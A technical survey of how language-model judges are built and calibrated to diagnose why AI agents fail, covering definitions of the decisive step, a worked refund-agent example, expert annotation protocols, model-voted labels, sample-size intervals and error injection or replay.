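# Calibrating language-model judges that diagnose why an AI agent failed

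## What a diagnosing judge is asked to name

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, by calling tools, reading what they return, or exchanging messages with other agents. The full record of one attempt is a run (papers also say trajectory, trace or log). Agents fail often and their runs are long, so developers increasingly use a second language model to read them. This model can be a scoring judge, which grades the run, most simply as pass or fail, or a diagnosing judge, which names the cause of a failure. The diagnosis may be a step, an agent, a category of error, an explanation in prose, or several of these.

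A failure rate is enough for someone deciding whether to ship an agent, but someone trying to improve it needs to know what to change. To provide this, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, propose moving the judge from scoring to diagnosis. This makes the judge's answers much harder to check, even though the same model reads the same record.

### What changes when the question is "why"

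A question about causes has at least as many possible answers as the run has steps, while a pass-or-fail question has only two. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnosing judges on failed runs that average 66 steps, the longest of which has 152. A random guess would pick the right step about once in sixty tries, and a judge may also have to give a category or an explanation.

Whether a run passed or failed is also easy to check. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program compares the final state of the database with the state that correct actions would have produced. A developer with such a program can catch a bad scoring judge in an afternoon. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, caught one, built on Mistral-24B, that called 99% of their runs failures. Since 596 of the 660 runs had failed,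 a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right 90% of the time. The probabilities that Mistral-24B attached to its verdicts separated failed from successful runs no better than guessing.

No such program exists for causes, because a run records what happened, while a cause depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises much of the field for defining causes by what a correction would change, then letting a judge work from the transcript without trying the correction. AgentLocate, one of the systems that the paper criticises, "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory". The approximation may be good, but reading the judge's answer will not show whether it is.

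Several answers may also be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that could have answered a question either by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expects a web search blames the step where the team started coding, while one who finds code acceptable blames a later step. When three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs, only 16.2% of the steps marked by anyone were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of that disagreement is presumably due to oversight and fatigue, but careful analysts would still disagree about the web-or-code example.

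Finally, a diagnosing judge starts by assuming that something went wrong. In their after-the-fact test, Canale and Soulis tell the judge in the prompt that the run failed its acceptance check, but not why. The judge will nearly always find a mistake, because long runs contain many. Barke and colleagues counted 6.7 failures per run in the longest-running system they studied, including failures that the agents later repaired. So a judge can accurately describe a real mistake and still be wrong about why the run failed.

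### A refund that went wrong

A short invented run makes the differences easier to see. A customer's $200 order arrived late, and an agent has to pay the compensation that company policy allows. The current policy gives 10%, so the right amount is $20. An older version gave 20%. (Canale and Soulis build their own refund tasks from similar traps, with an outdated policy filed among the current documents.)

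| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's message |
| 2 | Looks up the order: $200, nine days late |
| 3 | Searches the policy documents, gets both versions with their dates, and opens the old one |
| 4 | Checks that the customer has had no earlier refund |
| 5 | Checks that the payment card on file is valid |
| 6 | Refunds $40, which nobody can recall |
| 7 | E-mails the customer to confirm the refund |
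| 8 | Marks the task as complete without checking the amount against the current policy |

The acceptance check records a failure because the amount is $40 instead of the expected $20. Three annotators read the run. Annotator A blames step 3, because the wrong amount followed from the wrong document. B blames step 6, because before then the company had lost nothing and the agent could still have fixed the mistake. C blames step 8, because an agent that handles money should check its work, and a check would have exposed the mistake. All three read the run correctly, but each has a different idea of what a cause is.

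### The decisive step

The most widely used idea comes from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs that appeared in 2025. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and where several steps pass that test, the earliest counts. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) writes this out formally. Take a failed run τ. Let a(t) be the action at step t, and a\*(t) the ideal action at that point. Now build a second run, R(τ, t): keep everything before step t, replace a(t) with a\*(t), and let the agents and their environment continue from there. Then

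K(τ) = { t : R(τ, t) succeeds }

t\* = min K(τ)

where K(τ) is the set of steps whose correction flips the outcome and t\* is the decisive step. The responsible agent is the one that acted at t\*.

In the refund run, opening the current policy at step 3 leads to a $20 refund, and paying $20 at step 6 also produces a success, so both steps belong to K. Correcting step 8 does not help, because the agent then discovers that it has overpaid but cannot get the money back. So K = {3, 6}, the decisive step is 3, and A is right. B named step 6, which is in K but is not the earliest, and C named a step that is not in K.

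Which step counts as decisive depends on what "ideal action" means. If the corrector may substitute any action, it could have the agent open the current policy at step 2 instead of the order. The agent might then look up the order next and never search for a policy. Step 2 would join K and, being earlier, would become the decisive step, although nothing was wrong with it. *Who Broke the System?* avoids this by looking for the earliest *incorrect* decision. A benchmark that scores a judge by whether its correction works has no such restriction. Canale and Soulis accept the consequence and reward an effective intervention whether or not it is at the earliest cause. The formula also treats success as a yes or no, but a real agent's results vary between attempts. Even with the right policy open, it might pay the wrong amount one time in five.

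*DCFA* (2026) argues that the decisive step is the most actionable point for repairing a failure. It contrasts this step with the labels in two other benchmarks, AgentErrorBench, which marks the mistakes that set off a cascade, and TRAIL, which marks every error in the run. The decisive step is the right label for someone who intends to restart the run with one thing changed, but people with other goals need different labels.

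### Rival targets and the decisions they serve

| What the judge names | Refund run | A decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction flips the outcome | 3 | Where to restart the run with one change |
| First failure after which recovery is impossible | 6 | Which actions need approval beforehand |
| First failure that the agent never recovers from | 3 | Which mistakes to fix, leaving aside those the agent repairs itself |
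| Earliest deviation in the agent's state that leads to the failure | 3 | Which beliefs and sources to verify |
| Every error | 3, 6, 8 | What to cover in a full audit |
| Category of error | Wrong choice despite adequate information | What kind of fix to build for many runs at once |
| Agent or task | Agent | Whether to change the agent at all |

The second and third rows are similar, and Barke and colleagues use both. They define the critical failure as the first *unrecoverable* one, but they tell annotators to work backward from the end of the run to the earliest failure from which the agent *does not recover*. The definition and the instructions give different answers on the refund run. After step 3 the agent could still have opened the current policy, so recovery became impossible only at step 6, and the definition favours B. But the agent never did recover from step 3, so the instructions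 favour A. A team that adopts this target has to choose between them.

Whether an error is unrecoverable also depends on the agent's environment. If the payment system let the agent recall refunds until it closed the case, the point of no return would move from step 6 to step 8, and C would be right even though the agent's actions were the same.

Naagarajan and Streif also look for a point of no return, the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the correct final state. They call this the decisive step. Opening a document changes nothing in the database, so their method would return step 6. Two papers can therefore report different decisive steps for the same run without either being wrong.

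Barke and colleagues annotated 44 runs that already had Who&When labels and chose the same step in 16. Both the definition and the annotators had changed, so the disagreement does not show how much the definition alone matters on real runs. In one case they describe, the Who&When label is step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not get the documents it needed. The orchestrating agent later gave the job to a file-reading agent, which tried to open a file at an invented path at step 33, and the run never recovered. Barke and colleagues conclude that step 3 was not the cause because the system recovered from it, which is correct under their definition. Under the Who&When definition, the answer depends on whether the run would have succeeded if the browsing agent had fetched the documents at step 3, since the file-reading agent would then not have been needed, and only running the agents again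 could settle that.

The earliest-deviation target comes from the engineering of dependable computers. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, take three terms from that field: a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the refund run, the fault is opening the old policy, the error is the resulting belief that the customer is owed 20%, and the failure is the $40 payment. Wang and colleagues traced the earliest such fault in 88 Who&When runs and compared it with the existing labels. The fault they traced matched the labelled step in 40 runs. It came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agent only acted on it at the labelled step. It came later in 11, mostly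 where the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and something else caused the failure. The counts are rough because a language model did the annotating and no human has yet checked a sample.

An early deviation isn't necessarily decisive. Suppose the refund agent had written in its notes at step 1 that late orders earn 20%. The deviation would then begin at step 1, but correcting the note might not change the outcome, because the agent could still open the old policy at step 3 and take the same figure from there. Step 1 would still be useful to a developer who wants to know how false information gets into the agent's memory.

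Categories abstract away from the position of the mistake. Barke and colleagues derived nine of them from their runs:

- ignoring instructions or the agreed plan
- inventing information
- making an invalid tool call
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding what the user wants
- working from an underspecified request
- facing a request that no tool supports
- running into a safety guardrail or access restriction
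- hitting a system failure

A category usually presupposes a step, so the annotators' disagreement about the step extends to the category. C's step 8 is plausibly a case of ignoring instructions, while A's step 3 belongs in a different category. The category may also be unclear when the step is settled. Wang and colleagues distinguish a wrong decision made on adequate information from a failure to take in an observation. At step 3, the search results included the dates of both policies, but the record may not show whether the agent saw them and chose badly or overlooked them. Wang and colleagues report that this kind of label was the hardest part of their protocol.

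Whether a category describes the symptom or the origin of a failure also matters. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", a category from the MAST taxonomy, but the faults behind those runs were of five kinds, including wrong decisions, fabricated facts and corrupted handoffs between agents. A developer who knows only that the verifier failed does not know what it should have checked.

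### Fault in the agent, fault in the task

Sometimes the agent is not to blame for a failure, though everything above assumes that it is. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, divides coding agents' failures into agent limitations and task defects. Task defects include ambiguous specifications, flaky tests (which pass or fail unpredictably) and broken environments. Someone comparing agents should not count a broken test against them. Task defects should also be kept out of the data for reinforcement learning, where each failure acts as a negative reward, because otherwise the agent learns to avoid correct behaviour.

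The failure in the refund run is the agent's fault only because the search results showed the dates. Without them, the agent could not have known that its policy was out of date, and the fault would lie with the task even though every recorded action was the same. The acceptance check could also be wrong. If its author had copied the 20% rate from the old policy, an agent that paid the correct $20 would fail, and a diagnosing judge that starts from the premise of failure would look for a mistake the agent had not made.

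Hu and colleagues automated the division with a system called AutoTriage. Its judge is an agent that can execute code, run the tests and read error logs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. They tested three models, each with the text alone, with read-only access, and with the full sandbox. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond that expected by chance) of 0.833. Human annotators reached 0.929 with each other. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports human agreement above 0.84 on 158 cases from two benchmarks, and finds that the share of defective tasks differs considerably between them. These figures are high for failure diagnosis, but the question is coarse. When the weaker models were wrong, they tended to blame the task rather than the agent.

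*RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software upgrades, uses a finer version of the same split. Experts sort task-side defects into gaps in the instructions, tests stricter than the instructions warrant, problems with the environment, and grading errors. They sort model-side failures into wrong designs, bugs in sound designs, and errors the agent found but did not fix.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming an agent. To do this, a team runs the same candidate solution with one controlled change, such as a different environment, and checks whether the candidate still fails. It also says that the fault may not lie with any agent. If a fault came in through shared data or an outdated permission, naming the last agent to touch it directs the repair to a part that worked correctly.

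Wang and colleagues searched the text of the records in Who&When and found that, in 26 of the benchmark's 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the orchestrating agent. Because this finding came from a plain text search, it does not depend on anyone's judgement about causes. In 25 of the 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The benchmark labels the orchestrator as at fault in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent in the other 21. A judge scored on these runs earns credit for blaming, for instance, the web browser, when at least part of the trouble was a filter outside every agent.

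### When no single step decides

*Who Broke the System?* defines the decisive step only for runs where K(τ) has at least one member.

Omissions are the most common difficulty. An agent that hands the customer over to a human colleague instead of paying a $20 refund has done no damage, and the goal is still within reach. Under the point-of-no-return definition, this failure has no decisive step, because no action made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of their 596 failures, or 11.1%. The rate was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks, so the average is not a reliable guide to other kinds of agent. For the remaining failures, they label the point where the agent gave up, which they call a convention. The Who&When definition works a little better for omissions, because replacing the handover with the refund makes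 the run succeed. But if the task needed four more actions, replacing the handover with one of them helps only if the agent then does the others by itself.

K can also be empty when a run contains two independent errors. For example, the acceptance check might also require that the confirmation e-mail reach only the customer, and at step 7 the agent might send it to another customer with the same name. Correcting the policy at step 3 or the payment at step 6 would still leave the e-mail going to the wrong person, and if only the e-mail were corrected, the company would still have paid $40. Each error is enough to make the run fail, so no single correction rescues it. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault that also led to the failure in 34 of 95 runs, and in 8 of these the second fault was in the surrounding software. K may not be empty in all 34, but the situation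 does not look rare.

Errors can also cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the company requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $30, and the agent skips it. The supervisor would have caught the wrong amount, so the run fails only because the agent made both mistakes. Correcting either one produces a success, so K contains both. "Take the earliest" then selects one by convention, although the other is just as much a cause and may be easier to fix.

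*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the blame using the Shapley value from game theory. Each step's share is its contribution to the outcome, averaged over every order in which one could intervene on the steps. In the example of the wrong amount and the misdirected e-mail, correcting either error first changes nothing, and then correcting the other turns the failure into a success. Averaged over the two orders, each error gets a share of one half. The paper's version resamples a step from the same agent instead of supplying a correct action, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. It has been tested on synthetic cases with known answers, but how it behaves on messy real runs is not yet known. Even without this method, a judge's answer format should at least allow "none" and "more than one".

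### How Who&When put the question to a model

Who&When came with three methods for asking a judge to locate the decisive mistake. In the first, the judge reads the whole run at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads step by step, deciding after each whether the decisive mistake has just occurred, and stops at the first yes. The third is a binary search, in which the judge says which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

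The refund run shows each method's weakness. A judge that reads the whole run at once can use the $40 payment when evaluating step 3, but in a long run it has to pick one step out of a great deal of text. A judge that goes step by step must evaluate step 3 before reaching the payment, and if it wrongly flags step 1 or 2, the search ends there. Binary search needs only three questions for eight steps, but the first is whether the mistake lies in steps 1 to 4 or steps 5 to 8. A and B disagree about this, and a wrong answer can't be corrected later. On one set of runs, Barke and colleagues found that the step-by-step method used 16 times as many model calls as reading the whole run at once.

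The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The step figure covers a wide spread, with Naagarajan and Streif citing reported accuracies of 25.5% on the shorter runs and 8.8% on the longer ones. Newer models have since scored higher. On the shorter runs, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 45% to 50% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On the longer runs, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 25% to 39% for five recent commercial models.

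Agent accuracy is the easier test, and it can make a judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent but pick the wrong step. The refund run has only one agent, so every judge would score 100% on it.

Some of the early difficulty may have come from vague prompts. Barke and colleagues changed the Who&When judge's prompt to ask for the first unrecoverable step, then compared it with a plain judge of their own, whose prompt spelled out their human annotators' procedure and their nine categories. Both used GPT-5. On 29 customer-service runs, step accuracy was 17.2% for the modified Who&When judge and 32.2% for their own, a difference of four or five runs. On 16 runs from another system, the two tied at 56.3%. This evidence is thin, but it fits the common-sense view that a judge should know what a label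 means if it has to match it.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

People who build judges use "calibration" in two senses. One is adjusting a judge's prompt, examples or underlying model until its answers agree with a trusted reference, usually a set of human labels. They measure this agreement with metrics such as step accuracy or kappa, on which AutoTriage reached 0.833.

Calibration in the other sense, which comes from forecasting, concerns the judge's stated confidence. A judge has calibrated confidence if about 70% of the diagnoses it makes with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

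A judge can agree well with the reference labels and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose one judge names the labelled step in 70% of runs and always states 95% confidence, while a second names it in 40% of runs and always states 40%. The first agrees better with the reference, but anyone who relies on its stated confidence will trust it too much. The second is perfectly calibrated, but because its confidence never changes, it can't be used to tell which diagnoses are more likely to be right. A developer who reads every diagnosis before acting may prefer the first judge, but one who wants to automate repairs above a confidence threshold can use neither as it stands.

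Both senses need a reference that settles which diagnoses are right, so the annotators' disagreement affects both. If a judge attributes the refund run's failure to step 6 with 90% confidence, it is wrong and overconfident according to A's label, but right and, if anything, slightly underconfident according to B's.

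## Collecting causal labels from human experts

The reference labels for judging diagnoses usually come from people who read the failed runs. Researchers sample the runs, write a guideline, screen and train annotators, have them label independently and record their doubts, reconcile their differences, and audit the result, roughly in that order. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) established this procedure with the Who&When dataset in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed nearly the same procedure for 307 failures from two low-code platforms in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*.

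### Choosing the runs

The choice of runs to label determines which kinds of failure a judge's step accuracy measures. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) built RootSE, a labelled set of coding-agent failures. They started with 500 candidate runs and removed those with defective tasks: 88 had ambiguous descriptions, and another 48 had tests that checked for things the description never mentioned. They then kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may have separate causes, with no single earliest one. This cut the set from 364 runs to 102. The labels are cleaner as a result, but a judge that does well on RootSE has been tested on few runs with two independent errors, and a team's own agent will probably produce many.

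A team that wants to know how well a judge will do on its own agent should sample that agent's failures at random, and label awkward runs as awkward instead of discarding them. It should also decide early what counts as a step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small model to find decisive steps, had to exclude two Who&When runs because the labelled step was the output of a terminal rather than an agent's action.

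### Writing the guideline

Annotation guidelines have to match the definition of the label, and published ones sometimes don't. Who&When defines the decisive step by what a correction would change, but its written guideline requires annotators to choose the responsible agent first, going by the most serious mistake if several agents erred, and then to find a step by that agent. Suppose two agents had shared the refund run, one reading the policy and the other paying. An annotator who considers a wrong payment more serious than a wrong document would blame the paying agent and label step 6, although step 3 is decisive. Annotators must also choose one agent even when none made an obvious mistake, so they cannot answer "none".

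MP-Bench, the set of 289 runs from In and colleagues, has a similar gap. The benchmark presents its marks as failure-inducing steps, but annotators were instructed to judge whether each action was correct. Under those instructions, a wrong action would be marked incorrect even if the agent repaired it two steps later and it caused no failure.

RootSE's short guideline deals well with the common problem that agents think aloud. It counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still weighing hypotheses. Three experts drafted criteria separately and then merged them, which is an easy way to find out early where people interpret the task differently.

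Categories need their own rules, because several often fit the same step. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, label dangerous mistakes by agents that nobody is attacking. Their annotators put five questions to each suspect step:

1. Did the user authorise this action?
2. Can the system support it?
3. Does evidence back the agent's judgement about external facts?
4. Did the agent follow the required process before acting?
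5. Does the agent correctly track what has already happened?

The first "no" determines the category, even if a later question would also get a "no". Eight further rules cover borderline cases. If a tool returns a price of $120 and the agent reports $90, the error is about external facts, but if an e-mail fails to send and the agent reports success, the error is about the state of the task. Another rule is to judge the mechanism and ignore how much harm followed.

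On the refund run, step 3 passes the first two questions and fails the third, because the dates in the search results contradicted the agent's choice of policy. Step 6 arguably fails the first question, since the company authorised only what the current policy allows. A developer who saw the label "unauthorised" might tighten permissions, even though the problem was in a document. Ordered questions help annotators agree, but the category they agree on may not be the one that helps with the repair.

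### Annotators, hours and doubts

In and colleagues hired annotators through a freelancing site and screened them in two stages. Candidates first explained in an interview, in their own words, what failure attribution is and how they would do it. They then labelled several test runs, which the researchers checked for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. The three people who passed had from five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Such screening excludes careless annotators, but it can also exclude people who merely disagree with the researchers about causes, so the test runs should have undisputed answers.

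Labels from "three experts" can vary in independence more than the phrase suggests. For Who&When, three experts each labelled a third of the runs. They then discussed the uncertain cases together, and finally each expert checked another's labels. A label that the first expert felt sure about was therefore read independently by only that expert, then checked by a second who had already seen the label. In MP-Bench and RootSE, every annotator read every run, which is necessary for measuring agreement over the whole set.

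The three Who&When experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on labelling, about 84 in total, or 27 minutes per run. Some of that time went on checks outside the run. If an agent failed to find something on the web, the annotator had to visit the site to see whether the information was there. MP-Bench took about 346 hours, or 72 minutes per run, but that covered three full readings of each run, so one reading averaged 24 minutes. Readings averaged 31 minutes for runs from a hand-built system, which averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes for runs from automatically assembled teams, which averaged 8. MP-Bench's annotators marked every step and wrote reasons, yet they took no longer per reading than Who&When took to name one step per run. The comparison is loose, because the people and the runs differ and Who&When's hours may include discussion, but it suggests that most of the time goes into understanding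 the run, and that asking for more detail after that adds little.

Zhang and colleagues asked each expert to separate the labels they were certain of from those they had any doubt about, and used the answers to decide which labels to discuss. Each expert doubted between 15% and 30% of their labels. The experts' confidence in each label is worth keeping after the discussion too, preferably as a percentage, because it is reasonable for a judge to report low confidence on the same runs that the experts were unsure about.

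### What one record should hold

A step number alone is a poor record, since nobody can later tell why the annotator chose it. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, ask for much more in their set of 270 failures by agents that work from images, such as screenshots. Their annotators label four components:

- **The source**, as a span of steps. Errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome do not count.
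- **The type of error**, with one label for the stage where it arose, such as observation or reasoning, and another for the mechanism, such as misreading a value or attaching it to the wrong object.
- **The evidence**. Each item points to a place in the run and states what fact it establishes. Items may also count against the diagnosis.
- **The spread**, as a chain of later events. Annotators may link two events only if the run supports the influence of one on the other, not just because one came after the other.

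Two more fields come from other protocols. Ma and colleagues ask for a repair strategy, and In and colleagues ask for the ideal action. The repair may not belong at the labelled step. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a travel planner ignored travel time when dividing up the task because its prompt gave no constraints for doing this, and the fix was to add a sentence to the prompt.

Annotator A's record for the refund run could look like this:

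| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Earliest step whose correction flips the outcome |
| Source | Step 3 to step 3 |
| Other faulty steps | 6 (pays the wrong amount), 8 (closes the task without checking) |
| Category | Stage: reasoning. Mechanism: unsuitable choice. Alternative: overlooked the dates |
| Whose fault | The agent's, because the search results showed both dates |
| Evidence | Step 3: both versions listed with dates, old one opened. Step 6: payment of $40, which is 20% of $200. Acceptance check: expected $20 |
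| Spread | The 20% rate from step 3 sets the amount at step 6. Steps 4 and 5 play no part. Step 8 misses the error |
| Ideal action | At step 3, open the policy with the later date |
| Repair | Remove the old policy from the search index, or tell the agent to compare dates |
| Confidence | 80%. With the right policy open, the agent might still have paid the wrong amount |
| What the annotator saw | The whole run and the expected amount, but no model's draft |

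In and colleagues tell their annotators to describe the ideal action without writing down what would have happened next. This is a good rule because an annotator who writes "opens the current policy and refunds $20" has assumed that opening the policy would lead to the refund, which is what makes the step decisive. Annotators also record an alternative category because at least three of Fine-MFA's nine mechanisms fit step 3: choosing an unsuitable option, relying on out-of-date information, and reconciling conflicting information wrongly.

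### One faulty step, or all of them

Because each reading takes so much effort, there is a good case for having experts mark every faulty step and flag one as decisive. With the full list, a team can change its target later without rereading anything. If it decides to focus on irreversible actions, for example, step 6 is already marked. The list is less useful without the flag, because a developer would see three mistakes and not know which to fix. Who&When recorded only the decisive step, so a judge that names step 6 would be counted as just as wrong as one that names step 1.

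### Whether to force a consensus

The published sets treat disagreement in quite different ways:

| Set | Independent readers per run | What happens when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One | Doubtful cases go to discussion until everyone is persuaded |
| MP-Bench | Three | Every mark stays, and steps rank by how many people marked them |
| RootSE | Two | Discussion, then a third expert |
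| Fine-MFA | Two | A model reviews both versions, then the two people agree on one |
| HINTBench | Three, who accept or reject a proposed label | The run leaves the set |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided majority votes. This keeps two hurried annotators from outvoting a careful one, but it also favours whoever argues best. RootSE guards against this by having the third expert label the disputed runs alone before joining the discussion. HINTBench has the strictest rule, drawing its synthetic runs only from the 685 of 1,147 candidates that all three annotators accepted. A judge tested on those runs therefore probably sees an easier mix of cases than in the full set of candidates.

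Only some disagreements are worth settling. If B chose step 6 because B missed the dates in the search results, discussion will correct the oversight. If B knows about the dates and still thinks the cause is the irreversible payment, discussion will at most teach B to write "3". In that case, the guideline should specify which kind of cause to label, and the team should keep B's label as the answer to a different question. Either way, the team should save each annotator's independent label and written explanation before discussion starts. In and colleagues use GPT-5.1 to merge the three annotators' explanations into one, then compare judges' explanations with the merged text. Their ranking of judges barely changed when they used other models for the merging, but a team can't assume the same for its own data, and the original explanations are easy to keep.

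### Testing the labels

Annotators can agree on a step that wasn't decisive, so Wang, Xie and Huo tested some of RootSE's labels directly. They drew 30 runs at random. In each, the annotators wrote a corrected version of the labelled step without consulting the reference solution, left everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded.

This is stronger support than most labelled sets have. But Wang, Xie and Huo describe no placebo, in which the agent resumes from the same point with its original action, so some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. An expert's correction may also do more than fix one step, for example by replacing a muddled plan with a good one. And the test can't show that the labelled step was the earliest decisive one, because nobody tried correcting the steps before it. Wang, Xie and Huo claim only that the step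 lies on a causal path to the failure.

### What annotators should see

MP-Bench's annotators get the correct answer to the task, or have to work it out if the data lacks it. Diagnosing a failure is hard without the answer. An annotator who doesn't know that the refund should be $20, and who overlooks the policy dates, will find nothing wrong with the run. But knowing the answer risks hindsight bias, because it makes step 3 look like an obvious blunder even in the version of the run where the search results have no dates.

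There is some evidence from judges, though not from people, on whether seeing the correct answer helps locate the error. On Who&When's shorter runs, GPT-4o reading step by step named the labelled step in 25.5% of runs with the correct answer and 15.3% without it. On RootSE, the judge that Wang, Xie and Huo designed did worse with a reference solution (49.0%) than without one (52.0%), but the difference is only three runs and may be noise. They suspect that the reference solution drew attention to the code changes and away from earlier planning mistakes. A reference could mislead people in the same way when it is only one of many valid solutions. A reasonable compromise is to have annotators label each run without the answer, then let them see it and revise their labels, and to store both versions.

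Showing annotators a model's draft saves time, but they then only have to find a label defensible, which is easier than choosing it unprompted. HINTBench's annotators accept or reject labels that come with the run, because HINTBench planted most of the errors with a model's help. If a draft lists step 6 as the cause of the refund run's failure, a tired annotator A may well accept it, since $40 was indeed wrong. Fine-MFA protects the annotators' first labels by bringing in its model only after both have finished. The final labels may still drift toward the model's review, since the annotators use it when they reconcile their versions.

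### Labels that models vote on

Models can also replace the annotators. To get training data for ReCast, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs. The usable answers were unanimous in 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 went to manual review, so about three quarters of the labels had no human review.

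Training on these votes seems to work tolerably. ReCast ranked the human label first in 33% of Who&When's longer runs, so the votes carry information about how people would label a run. Using them to test a judge is more problematic, because three models that learned from similar text and answer the same prompt do not vote independently. For instance, they may all prefer the step where the damage becomes visible, and then they will all choose step 6 of the refund run.

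Suppose that the voted label is right in 60 runs out of 100, and that the voters all make the same mistake in the other 40. A judge that always agrees with the voters scores 100% against their labels, although it is right in only 60 runs. A better judge also gets those 60 right, finds the true cause in 20 of the other 40, and repeats the voters' mistake in the remaining 20. It is right in 80 runs but scores only 80%. The worse judge ranks higher because the score measures agreement with the voters. Manual review of split votes doesn't catch these mistakes, because a person never sees the runs where all three models agree on the wrong label.

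The problem affects benchmarks as well as training data. As Jin and colleagues describe AFTraj-2K, several models label its natural failures by proposing and verifying the decisive step. A team that uses models to save money on labeling should have people label a random sample of the unanimous runs without seeing the votes, and check how often they pick the same step as the models. It should also exclude the voting models, and preferably closely related models, from the judges it tests.

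### How many runs to label

If a judge names the labelled step in a share p of n runs, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 30% accuracy on 100 runs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the interval about ±9. The table uses Wilson's version of the binomial interval, which behaves better for small sets and for shares near 0% or 100%.

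| Measured step accuracy | 50 runs | 100 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% to 21% | 6% to 17% | 7% to 15% |
| 30% | 19% to 44% | 22% to 40% | 24% to 37% |
| 50% | 37% to 63% | 40% to 60% | 43% to 57% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many runs. Fifty runs are enough to tell a useless judge from a decent one, but little else. Who&When has 58 longer runs, and a judge that gets 17 of them right (29%) has an interval from 19% to 42%. That interval contains the full range of 25% to 39% that Zheng and colleagues found among five commercial models. RootSE's 30 successes out of 30 are likewise compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

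Comparing two judges on the same runs is more efficient, because only the runs where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. On RootSE's 102 runs, Wang, Xie and Huo's judge was right on 29 that the strongest rival that simply prompts a model got wrong, and the rival was right on 7 that their judge got wrong. The difference is 22 runs, or 21.6 points, with an interval from about 11 to 32. Small improvements take many more runs to detect. If a new prompt gains 5 points and the two versions differ in correctness on a fifth of the runs, the interval is still about ±6 points with 200 runs, and excluding zero takes around 300.

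These intervals understate the uncertainty in two ways. First, they are calculated as if every label were correct, and labelling more runs doesn't fix errors caused by a bad guideline. Second, they treat the runs as independent. Fine-MFA, for example, includes several failures of the same task, and these tend to resemble each other. With four runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between a judge's results on them, 200 runs give about as much information as 80 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 3 × 0.5).

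At MP-Bench's pace of 24 minutes per reading, 120 hours of expert time is enough for 300 readings. A team could assign one reader to each of 300 runs, but the narrow interval would then describe agreement with one person's opinion. It could instead have three people read each of 100 runs and accept an interval of ±9 points. A third option is to label 240 runs, with all three annotators reading 30 of them and one annotator reading each of the rest. This keeps the interval near ±6 points and gives some idea of how much the labels depend on the annotator.

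## Establishing causes by injecting errors and re-running the agent

When experts label a decisive step, they predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An experiment can measure the outcome instead. Injection puts an error into a successful run at a known position and checks that the run then fails. Replay returns to one step of a failed run, changes the action there, and runs the agent from that point to see whether it now succeeds. Both take computing time instead of expert hours and work best in an environment that can restart from the middle of a run.

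### Planting an error in a successful run

*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, all made from successful ones. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject a single error there, and let the agents continue. They keep the run only if it now fails. They label it with the agent, the step and the type of error, which they know because they chose them. Jin and colleagues, who trained ReCast on part of the set, count 26 source benchmarks, 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error, from faulty perception to poor coordination between agents.

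In the refund task, an experimenter starts with a run in which the agent opened the current policy at step 3 and paid $20. The experimenter repeats steps 1 and 2 word for word, makes the agent open the old policy at step 3, and lets it continue. If the agent pays $40, the experimenter adds the new run to the set with step 3 as its label, and nobody has to choose between steps 3, 6 and 8.

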